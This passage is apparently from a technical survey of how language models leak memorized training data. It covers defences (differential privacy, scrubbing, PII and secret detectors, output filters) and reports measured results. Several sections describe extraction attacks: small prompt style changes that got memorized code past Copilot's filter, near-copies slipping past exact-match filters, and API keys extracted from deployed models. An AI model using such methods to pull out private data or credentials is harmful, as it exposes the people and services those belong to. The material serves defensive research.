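At ε = 2, the factor is e^2, or about 7.4. Suppose the piano teacher's page is one record and that, without it, the trained model has a one in ten million chance of giving 555-0142 as her number, the same as guessing seven digits at random. With the page in the training set, the chance is at most 7.4 in ten million, plus δ, so being in the data adds almost no risk for her. At ε = 8, a common choice in experiments, the factor is about 2,980 and the limit rises to about 3 in 10,000.

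The guarantee covers one record, and the developer decides whether a record is a sentence, a document or everything that one person wrote. If the teacher's number is in ten records, finding the limit for all ten means applying the inequality ten times, removing one record each time. Each step multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(10ε), and the δ terms grow as well. At ε = 2 this factor is e^20, or about 485 million. Multiplying it by one in ten million gives 48.5, and since no probability can exceed 1, the inequality then places no limit on the probability.

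A developer who expected ten copies could aim for ε = 0.2 per record to bring the total back to 2. But Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that nobody knows in advance how many records share the same information, and that planning for the worst case damages the model badly. Removing the copies first might help, but deduplication can itself weaken the formal guarantee.

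### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually use DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) to train models with differential privacy. In ordinary training, a program computes a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows which way to change each weight to improve the predictions, and the program moves the weights a small step in that direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so move the weights a long way towards fitting that example.

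DP-SGD prevents this by computing a separate gradient g for each example and clipping it, which means shortening it if its length ‖g‖ is above a fixed limit C:

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

If each example's gradient is clipped to a maximum length of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays the same. After clipping, no single example can change the batch's total gradient by more than C.

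The program then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise is about as large as the most that one example can contribute, so the result reveals little about whether that example was in the batch. A pattern that thousands of examples share still stands out from the noise because their contributions add up. The program also draws each batch at random, which hides the steps that used a given example. A separate calculation combines the privacy loss from all the steps into the final ε and δ.

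Noor and colleagues tested whether clipping would be enough without the noise. They planted contact details between one and 50 times in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters. After ordinary training, they extracted 94.7% of the items that appeared 20 times in a Llama model's data. Clipping reduced that to 38.7%, but they still extracted every item that appeared 50 times. For one Gemma model, clipping raised the share extracted at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

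With noise added at ε = 5, all 9,600 extraction attempts failed, as did ten random tries per item. For an item in 50 records, the combined ε is 250, which gives no meaningful formal guarantee. But the guarantee describes the worst possible attack on the worst possible data, and actual leakage can be far lower. The experiment covered only small models and simple attacks, though, and the protection made the models much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would give about 33%. The best of the four models fell from 87% to 74%.

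### Why later use cannot weaken the guarantee

Nothing that anyone does with a differentially private model can weaken its guarantee, unless they consult the private data again. This is the post-processing property, and its proof is short. Let f be any procedure that takes the trained model as its input, and let T be a set of results that f might produce. Let S be the set of models that f turns into a result in T. The definition already covers S, so

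Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

If f makes random choices of its own, the same argument holds for each choice and therefore for the average.

The procedure f could be a million prompts, further training on unrelated text, or an attack not yet invented. It can also be inspecting the weights directly, because the weights are the output that the definition protects.

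The condition about private data matters when adding a filter. A detector that masks phone numbers by their format doesn't use the training set, so it leaves the guarantee intact. If a matching filter is built from the training set, the property no longer applies to the whole system.

Data used for fine-tuning needs its own protection. The models that Noor and colleagues fine-tuned included VaultGemma, which had been pretrained with differential privacy. After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers could still extract from it 45.8% of the contact details that occurred 50 times in the new data.

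### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD, on the same 13 trillion tokens as the earlier Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee protects individual sequences because the training program splits long documents and packs short ones together. It treats each copy of a repeated document as a separate unit. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that a document could enter the training mix up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. For seven copies, the combined ε is 14 and the factor e^ε is about 1.2 million, so the well-known ε of 2 overstates the protection of the most repeated documents.

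In *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that when protection applies to each sequence, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They consider per-user protection better when developers can tell which data belong to whom, which is seldom possible for web pages.

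Google tested VaultGemma for memorization with the 50-token test on about a million samples of its training data. It found no copies, either exact or differing by up to 10%, whereas every earlier Gemma model had a measurable rate of memorization.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi object to testing with randomly drawn passages, because most occur only once and models seldom memorize those anyway. They instead used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

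This does not contradict Google's guarantee, which does not cover text that many sequences share. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company can check how often these passages occurred in it. Still, a reduction of about 30% is far from the result of Google's own test, which found no memorised text. The guarantee would not cover a phone number copied to forty websites either.

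Differential privacy at this scale greatly reduces a model's quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B (a newer model of the same size trained without differential privacy), and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
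| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that models trained with differential privacy are roughly five years behind those trained without it. Part of the gap comes from the training itself, because DP-SGD works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose. VaultGemma's batches, for example, averaged about 518,000 sequences.

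The gap is widest in general knowledge because DP-SGD cannot distinguish a rare private fact from a rare public one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a six-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI systems newer than its earlier training data. They had the model write articles on the same AI topics and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 37.7% after ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never trained on the articles, reached 32.9%.

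The models trained with differential privacy learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge with false statements. This is a serious objection to the method for a hospital that wants both confidentiality and correct answers.

When it was released, VaultGemma was the largest open model fully pretrained with differential privacy, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, reports that Google has also fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. Fine-tuning is probably the more realistic use for now, because the model can first learn general knowledge from public text, and only the private data used afterwards needs protection.

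### Fine-tuning on private data

Lukas and colleagues compared scrubbing with differential privacy in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 models on court cases, company emails and reviews of health care providers. For the court cases, they generated about four million tokens from each model and counted how much of the personal data in the training set appeared in the output. They also tested a better-informed attacker, who has the text with a name masked and must choose the right name from 100 candidates. These are the results for a model with 774 million parameters.

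| | No defence | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right choice among 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference score | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing did best against extraction, but the finding of zero leaks probably overstates how well it worked. The researchers used automatic taggers both to scrub the text and to find the personal data they counted, so an item that the taggers missed would not be counted as a leak. Scrubbing also did little against membership inference, because the rest of each sentence stayed in the data, whereas differential privacy made that attack no better than guessing.

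Repeated records could explain the 3% that still leaked under differential privacy. The guarantee covered single records, but the same name can occur in many of them. Lukas and colleagues never saw a differentially private model leak an item that occurred only once, although undefended models sometimes did. They distinguish hiding who contributed a text from hiding whom it is about. If several people at a company write to each other about a colleague's cancer, differential privacy can conceal that any one of them wrote about it, but the model can still leak the diagnosis.

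Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text. Lukas and colleagues also masked the personal data in the undefended model's output, much as an output filter would, and perplexity rose from 9 to 14. By this measure, filtering worsened prediction as much as differential privacy did. Some of the increase follows from the filter's purpose, since a system that must not output names can't predict them.

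*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives a provable limit on extraction from fine-tuned models without adding noise to their training. The method combines the next-token probabilities of two fine-tuned models so that the result stays close to both. If one model never trained on a particular secret, the combination can't make that secret much more likely than that model does.

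In one example, there are ten possible next tokens, such as the ten digits. One model has memorized a number and gives the correct digit a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%. The other model gives every digit 10%. An older method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each digit and scales the results to add up to 100%. The memorized digit then gets 10/19, or about 53%, because the first model gave each of the other digits only 1%.

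Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean. This largely removes that distortion and gives the memorized digit a probability of 15%. If the same thing happened for all seven digits of a phone number, the chance of producing the whole number would be about one in 90 with the older method and one in 630,000 with the new one.

The new method also replaces most of the fine-tuned models' relative token probabilities with those of the original model. In the evaluation it kept only the 20 most important changes among some 32,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no loss of quality. Their proof that an attacker gains little rests on assumptions that they checked by experiment. The protection operates while the system generates text, so someone who steals the fine-tuned models can leave it out. Output filters have the same weakness, although the method's mathematics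 is closer to that of differential privacy.

### Using filters and training measures together

A third position is that developers need both kinds of protection, because each covers text that the other protects poorly. Differential privacy works best for rare text and gives the weakest guarantee for text that occurs in many records. A matching filter works better for well-known text such as famous song lyrics, which are easier to put on its list than an obscure phone number.

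Filters can also deal with details copied from the prompt and with complaints that arrive after training. Training measures that make a model less likely to produce memorized text leave the filter with fewer answers to block, so users get fewer refusals.

Developers already combine some of these measures. Google filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's training data before applying DP-SGD. Lukas and colleagues propose scrubbing only the items that differential privacy leaves exposed, such as names that occur many times, so that the model loses less useful text. Tyagi and colleagues present surprise masking as a complement to scrubbers and other tools.

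The benefit of combining training measures with an output filter depends on whether they miss different things. If training measures cut leaks by 90% and an output detector catches 80% of leaks, 2% of the original leaks get through, provided that the detector works equally well on the leaks that the training measures don't prevent. A developer who uses the same detector to scrub the training text and filter the output can't expect this reduction, because a phone number in a format that the detector missed the first time will probably get past it again.

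Common memorization scores do not reliably identify which items a model will leak. Noor and colleagues tested whether these scores could pick out the contact details that an attacker would extract. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of them reached 0.69, and a recent membership inference method reached 0.54. A developer who filtered only the items these scores flagged would have less work but would miss many of the items that leak.

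## How much personal data and how many secrets detectors miss

Matching filters handle short strings badly, so an output filter needs a detector to find phone numbers and passwords. Recall is the share of the personal data and secrets in a text that the detector catches. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are personal data or secrets. Many tests combine precision (P) and recall (R) in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

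Recall matters more for stopping leaks, because every item the detector misses reaches the user. Precision determines how many harmless answers the filter spoils.

### Patterns, entity recognizers and judges

The simplest detectors mark every string that fits a set pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits.

Some numbers also have a built-in checksum. For a payment card, the program doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are seven 1s and the 4, which give 14 + 8 = 22. The other eight digits add 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

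Only one random number in ten passes the checksum test for card numbers, so the test removes most false alarms from order numbers and similar strings. But if a model reproduces a memorized 16-digit card number with one wrong digit, the number fails the test and a strict detector misses the leak, even though the other 15 digits are right.

Names and diagnoses have no fixed form, so to detect them a developer needs an entity recognizer, a model trained on text in which people have labelled such items. It labels each token according to the words around it, so it can mark "Rose Hill" as a person in "Rose Hill called this morning" and as a place in "we climbed Rose Hill".

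A developer can also use a general language model as a detector, asking it to list the personal data in a text or to judge whether there is any. This is slower and more expensive, and the model's answer can itself leak the data. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found that the model they used as a judge tended to echo its instructions and write long answers, so they instructed it not to repeat anything and fixed the format of its reply.

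### Presidio and the OpenAI Privacy Filter

Microsoft's *Presidio* is a free toolkit that combines patterns, checksums and an entity recognizer. It also considers nearby words, so it rates digits as more likely to be a phone number when they follow "call me on". Developers can add their own rules or connect other detectors. Microsoft warns that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and advises users to add other protections.

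The OpenAI Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, relies entirely on a trained model. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop. OpenAI retrained a text-generating model to label text instead. For each token, the model computes the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means "nothing private", and the other 32 combine eight categories of private information with four positions (the beginning, middle or end of an item, or a whole item in one token). A program then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so an item can't end before it begins.

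The eight categories are names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. None covers health, religion or criminal records, so a developer who wants to mask a diagnosis has to train the model further.

The filter had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.94 on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts. It did much worse in OpenAI's own stress tests when the text gave no clue to what an item was. It caught 92% of phone numbers when a clue came first, as in "This is my home landline number", 57% when the clue came after the number, and 32% when there was no clue. Recall for secrets fell from 0.71 with a clue in front to 0.36 without one. Detection of email addresses hardly worsened, presumably because the @ sign is itself a clue.

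Missing context is a particular problem for output filters. If a user asks for a piano teacher's phone number and the model answers "555-0142", the question identifies the digits as a phone number. A filter that checks only the output receives seven bare digits, the kind of input on which the Privacy Filter misses two phone numbers in three. A provider could avoid this by passing the user's question to the detector along with the answer.

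Performance also varies by language and subject. When the clue came first, overall recall was 0.96 in English and 0.72 in Turkish. On a set of legal and medical questions, recall was 0.80 and precision only 0.41, partly because that set labels only the asker's own data. Further training on a tenth of the set's training examples raised both to 0.96, so a hospital or law firm would gain a lot from adapting the filter to its own texts.

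OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon names, regional naming customs and new credential formats, and that it can mask public places or harmless random strings. It presents the filter as one layer of protection among several and states that it doesn't guarantee anonymity, legal compliance or safety. OpenAI recommends keeping human reviewers in medical, legal and financial work. Human review is practical for a document archive, but hardly for a chatbot that has to answer in seconds.

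### What independent tests found

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The researchers had a language model write 13,427 records, such as emails, support tickets and log entries, containing invented personal data of 51 types in 25 languages. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of them, 40 in each language.

The researchers sorted the data types into tiers by sensitivity, and the highest tier covers religion, health, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, ethnicity and date of birth. The table gives recall on this tier and two overall F1 scores. The first score counts any overlap between the detector's marking and the real item as a match, while the second counts only markings with exactly the same boundaries.

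| Detector | Recall, most sensitive types | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| GLiNER (entity recognizer) | 0.42 | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.57 | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.636 | 0.602 |

Presidio missed 93% of the most sensitive items. This is unsurprising because it relies largely on patterns, and a phrase such as "diagnosed with asthma" contains no pattern to match. But it also missed 77% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles. The two language models did far better, and newer models have since replaced both, so the best detectors available now may miss less.

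The Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 somewhat overstates how well it works. According to Vats and colleagues, much of the score came from broad account-number labels, and the filter still had trouble with types such as religion. Its exact-boundary score is also only a third of its overlap score. This matters for masking because a filter that covers half an address leaves the other half readable.

In *REDACT*, Presidio caught only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an account, while GPT-4.1 caught 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84%. These misses are more worrying than Presidio's 7% score on a class called "obfuscated", which includes text that someone has already masked, such as "[NAME]" or "REDACTED". Missing a mask leaks nothing, but the class also contains strings garbled by scanning errors, which could still identify someone, and the published score doesn't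 separate the two.

The tiers are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Passwords and passport numbers are in the middle tier, though many people would rather reveal their religion than their bank password. Vats and colleagues raise the possibility that language models detect the sensitive types easily because the synthetic text states them plainly.

Presidio looks much better in a second test. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested Presidio, the widely used entity recognizer spaCy and the small language model Qwen2.5-3B on 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, which had typing errors, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. Presidio and Qwen caught the following shares of items.

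| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Location | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |
| Phone number | 0.800 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Payment card | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| US social security number | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |

Presidio caught every social security number even in the messy text, because the numbers have a fixed format that its pattern can match however garbled the surrounding sentence is. Its recall on locations fell from 0.725 to 0.457. SpaCy had the same two figures, since Presidio uses spaCy by default to find names and places. Running both tools would therefore not improve detection of locations.

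Qwen's score on payment cards dropped partly because the model often found the number but labelled it a social security number, which the test counted as a miss. A filter that masks both types would still have hidden the number, so the drop is less serious than it looks. A more serious problem is that Qwen returned unusable output for 14 of the messy examples, 2.5% of the total. The provider must then either withhold the answer or release it unchecked.

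Presidio's overall recall was 0.89 on the tidy examples and 0.78 on the messy ones, far above its results in *REDACT*. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each tool only on the types it fully supports, at most nine, and counted partial overlaps as detections, whereas Vats and colleagues counted all 51 types in 25 languages. A claim that a detector "finds 90% of personal data" therefore means little unless it specifies which data types were counted.

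Both tests used synthetic general text, not text that a model had memorized. Memorized text could be easier for a detector, since much of it consists of contact pages and email signatures with clear labels, or harder, if the model puts a real number in a new sentence or gets part of the number wrong. The detectors' recall on memorized text could therefore be well above or below the published figures.

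### Personal data in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a filter that checks only the final answer will miss any private data in the reasoning. Ahrend and colleagues tested six models by putting 11 types of made-up personal data into the prompt and then asking for it. On average, the models disclosed the data in 52.3% of tests when they answered directly and in 86.3% when told to reason step by step. Llama 3.3 disclosed social security numbers in 4% of its direct answers and in every answer with reasoning.

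The data in these leaks came from the prompt rather than from training, and memorized data might behave differently. The researchers also deliberately wrote the reasoning prompt to get around the models' reluctance to repeat personal data, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

The researchers compared four detectors on the models' output: simple rules, a small classifier based on word frequencies, an entity recognizer and a language model as judge. None was best for every model and every length of reasoning. A provider that switches to a new model should therefore test its filter again, even if the filter has not changed.

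### Recognizing a secret

Many services give their keys a fixed prefix and length, so a short pattern can find them. Google's API keys, for instance, begin with "AIza". Other credentials lack these features. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) lists eight kinds of credentials, including "generic secrets", which follow no standard format.

For strings without a known prefix, a detector can measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

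H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the string's characters that are a given character, and the sum runs over all the different characters in it. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0 bits per character. "x7Kq2vZ9" consists of eight different characters, each with p = 1/8, which gives 3 bits.

The word "keyboard" also has eight different letters, so its entropy is 3 bits too. Entropy doesn't distinguish short passwords from words. It works better on long strings, because a few common letters recur more often in English text than in a random key. But file fingerprints and identification codes look as random as keys, and passwords made of ordinary words don't look random.

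A live check tests whether a key works by sending it to the service it belongs to and seeing whether the service accepts it. Researchers often avoid this check because it means using someone else's credential without permission. An output filter does not need it, since masking an expired key does little harm.

Software companies already use scanners to search their own code for secrets, and a provider could run the same tools on a model's output. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports a test of three scanners on two sets of 400 credentials. Gitleaks caught 80% of one set and 90% of the other without a false alarm, and TruffleHog caught 60% of both. GitHub Autopilot caught every credential in both sets, though the paper warns against ranking the tools by these figures.

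Detection depended heavily on the text near the credential. Gitleaks failed to recognize keys followed by any of eight characters that often come after a key in real code. TruffleHog never caught an Amazon access key on its own but always caught one when the matching secret key was also present. This second gap is less dangerous than it sounds, because the access key is only an identifier and is useless without the secret key.

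Language models can reduce false alarms from pattern matching. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 score of 0.985 on 3,000 strings, half of them real secrets. But a pattern had already selected all of these strings, so the score doesn't account for secrets the pattern missed. The OpenAI Privacy Filter, which searches the code itself, had a recall of 0.965 on a set of credentials in source code, but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not part of a secret.

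### Credentials that code models have memorized

Programmers often leave keys in code they publish, and code models train on that code. An early study, *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), tested whether commercial and open code-completion tools would output 18 types of credentials. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. Two of the credentials the researchers obtained were valid, but they checked only low-risk types against live services, so the true number could be higher.

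Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, obtained 2,684 plausible secrets of six types from five open models. Of these, 1,076 (40%) were real, meaning that they either worked or appeared in public code on GitHub. The other 60% were probably made up, though some may have come from files that their owners had since deleted. The most common real secrets were test keys for the payment service Stripe, which give no access to money.

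Newer models also reproduce keys. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, 2026) obtained six keys from deployed versions of Qwen3, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All six matched public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the keys still worked.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers also extracted keys from open models that they had trained on known keys. Between about 2% and 24% of the well-formed keys they extracted were real, depending on the provider, with the lowest rates for OpenAI's keys and the highest for Google's and DeepSeek's. These rates are lower than the 40% that Nie and colleagues found, but they count only keys that the researchers had put into the training data.

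*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research showing that many secrets on GitHub stayed valid long after someone published them. The owner may not have noticed the mistake, or may have deleted the file without replacing the key. So a key that matches public code may still work, though it may also have expired years ago.

In these studies, researchers searched for keys with known formats, and an output filter that uses the same formats should catch nearly all of them. The studies reveal little about passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. A model may have memorized many of these, and a filter that relies on prefixes would miss them.

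### Why 95% recall is not enough for a whole record

Records in *REDACT* contain about 24 items of personal data on average. If a detector has 95% recall and misses each item independently, the chance that it catches all 24 is 0.95^24, or about 29%. About seven records in ten would still expose at least one item, and the detector would miss 1.2 items per record on average. For a 95% chance of catching all 24, it would need a recall of about 99.8%.

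Real misses are seldom independent. A detector that fails on one Turkish name will probably fail on others in the same record. In the extreme case, it might catch everything in 95% of records and nothing in the rest. Far fewer people would be exposed than if misses were independent, but those people would have all their data exposed. The 24 items also overlap, because the benchmark counts a full name, the first name and the surname separately.

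Most chatbot answers contain far fewer items, so a detector is more likely to catch them all. The messy examples in *Mind the Gap* have about four each. Presidio's recall on those examples is 0.78, so it would catch all four about 37% of the time, again assuming independence.

The harm from a missed detection depends on what else gets through. If the filter masks a piano teacher's name and address but misses her phone number, 555-0142, the output doesn't show whose number it is. If it masks the number but misses her name and a diagnosis, the reader learns about a medical condition, which she can't change the way she could change her number.

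### Why most alarms are false

Leaks are rare in ordinary use, so most of the outputs that even a good detector flags are false alarms. For example, if one output in 100,000 leaks memorized personal data, a detector that catches 95% of these leaks and flags 0.5% of clean outputs will raise more than 500 false alarms for each leak it catches.

If one output in 100,000 contains a leak, ten million outputs contain 100 leaks, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 0.5% of the outputs without leaks, or about 50,000, so only about one flag in 500 is correct. Perfect recall would add just five correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about one in 100,000.

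No company can have people read 50,000 answers to find 95 leaks, so the filter has to act on its own. Masking a few words in one answer out of 200 may be acceptable, but refusing that many answers would annoy many users and tempt the provider to make the detector less sensitive. The Privacy Filter has settings for this trade-off, and any setting that reduces false alarms will tend to let more leaks through.

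The same detector's flags are far more likely to be right during an attack. Nasr and colleagues found memorized personal data in 16.9% of the ChatGPT outputs they checked for it. With that share of leaks and the same recall and false alarm rate, about 97% of the flags would be right. A provider could therefore learn more from a sudden burst of flags on one account than from any single flag.

### Private, published or invented

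A false alarm rate of 0.5% may be optimistic, because many harmless answers contain real phone numbers, names and dates. The form of a number shows what kind of number it is, but not whose it is, whether the owner has published it, or whether it exists.

A pattern that detects phone numbers will match 555-0142 whether it is a piano teacher's private number, a restaurant's booking line, or digits the model made up because a phone number belonged at that point in the sentence. Checksums don't solve the problem. The card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes its checksum, but it belongs to nobody, and payment companies publish it for testing software.

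Secret detectors also mistake placeholders for real secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 209 conversations with coding assistants that an automatic search had flagged for secrets, and found real ones in 111. Many flagged strings were dummy values that the AI had written for the user to replace. The real keys came from users' prompts, so the study doesn't measure memorization, but a filter on a coding assistant would encounter similar placeholders.

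Context can help a detector distinguish public information from private. OpenAI trained the Privacy Filter to use the surrounding words for this, and has adapted a version for internal use that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. But in the sample email that OpenAI published with the filter, the masked items include a product's launch date, although OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a person, such as a date of birth.

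A list of the training texts could show whether a model copied a phone number or invented it, but not whether the number was private. For example, a piano teacher might put her number on a public web page but mean it for her pupils. If a model then writes "For piano lessons, call 555-0142", the sentence reads like an advertisement, and a detector trained to ignore business numbers would not flag it.

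## Whether memorized text gets through when its wording changes

Unlike a detector, a matching filter looks for particular text, so a model might get the same information past it in slightly different words. Ippolito and colleagues raised this objection in the same 2022 paper that introduced MemFree. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A filter for exact copies blocks only exact copies.
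2. A language model can produce close variants of text it has memorized.
3. The variants carry the same content as the original.
4. Blocking exact copies therefore does not stop training data from leaking.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it leaves open how much still leaks.

### How literal the filters are

MemFree blocks only exact copies because a Bloom filter can't recognize a near match. If one word of an n-gram changes, the hash functions give unrelated positions, and the filter finds no match.

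Other matching filters allow for small differences. BloomScrub ignores capitalization, spacing and punctuation, but it still needs an unbroken run of 25 matching characters, so it misses a copy with enough small changes. Copilot's filter withholds near matches as well as exact ones, though GitHub doesn't explain how close a near match has to be.

### Near-copies that passed Copilot's filter

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot in 2022 with the option to block public code switched on. They gave it the opening of a famous function from the video game Quake, and the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. When they made small style changes to the prompt that an honest programmer might make, Copilot wrote out the whole function in the new style.

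Sometimes the researchers got memorized text past Copilot's filter without changing the prompt. When they gave Copilot heavily repeated text from the Pile, it sometimes continued with a wrong capital letter, a small mistake or different spacing, and the filter let the result through. The spacing errors surprised them because GitHub's documentation said that the filter ignored whitespace.

These were individual examples, so they show that near-copies could pass but not how often. The researchers told GitHub and OpenAI about them before publishing, and GitHub may have improved the filter in the four years since the tests.

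The researchers also gave two versions of GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM the openings of licences, speeches, novels and songs, some with altered formatting. The models often continued with the memorized text even when the formatting was altered. They had no filter to block matching text, so this shows only that models other than Copilot could also carry memorized text over into another format.

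### Measuring a near-copy with BLEU

To count near-copies, researchers need a measure of similarity. Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score that researchers originally developed for machine translation. Let p₁ be the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the source, p₂ the share of its two-token runs, and so on up to p₄. Then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the source, and otherwise equals 1. An identical text scores 1, and a text that shares no run of four tokens with the source scores 0.

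Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage, and MemFree with n = 10 forces it to change one token in every ten. The output then contains five copied runs of nine tokens each. Its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 45/50, 40/49, 35/48 and 30/47, which give a BLEU score of about 0.76. Most readers would recognize the result as the same passage.

Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorized if its score was above 0.75. Without any filter, the measured memorization of the GPT-Neo models was up to twice as high as when only exact copies counted. Most prior work counts only exact matches, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out, so many studies may understate memorization. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) rejects exact matching for copies of thousands of tokens, because even an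 obvious copy of that length contains some differences.

A looser matching standard also flags more coincidental similarities. Ippolito and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that it may count too much or too little text as memorized. Cooper and colleagues instead base their threshold on how easily a model produces comparable passages it never trained on.

### How much MemFree reduced copying

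With MemFree on, the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 for all four sizes of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. A model that made only the changes the filter forced would score about 0.76, so the models must often have moved further from the source than the filter required. This may be because a model continues in a different direction once it has written an unexpected word. The score is therefore more favourable to the filter than it looks, though people often quote it as evidence that the filter failed.

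The test passages came from a sample with many heavily repeated texts, which are the hardest to protect. When the unfiltered output would have closely matched the source, MemFree usually reduced the similarity greatly. The reduction was largest for the most repeated passages. The filter's list left out rarer 10-grams, which may explain a little of the remaining similarity.

In the failures, MemFree changed only a few tokens and the model then returned to the memorized text. Many of these outputs were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of the samples, the filtered output was noticeably closer to the source than the unfiltered one, because the filter blocked a token that would have led the model away from the source.

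Ippolito and colleagues were right that a filter blocking every exact copy can still let recognizable copies through. But their results also show that such a filter removes much of the copying.

### The 2024 comparison of takedown methods

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested MemFree against other ways to stop a model from reproducing listed texts. They compared each output with the source on eight measures: two for exact runs of matching text, five for near-duplicates and one for similar meaning.

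The main score is a win rate, the probability that a method does better than another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen measure and example. The table shows MemFree's win rates on 1,000 news articles for different values of n, and the model's score on factual questions about those articles.

| Defence | Win rate | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| MemFree, n = 24 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
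| MemFree, n = 12 | 48.4% | 53.5% |
| MemFree, n = 6 | 63.0% | 47.3% |

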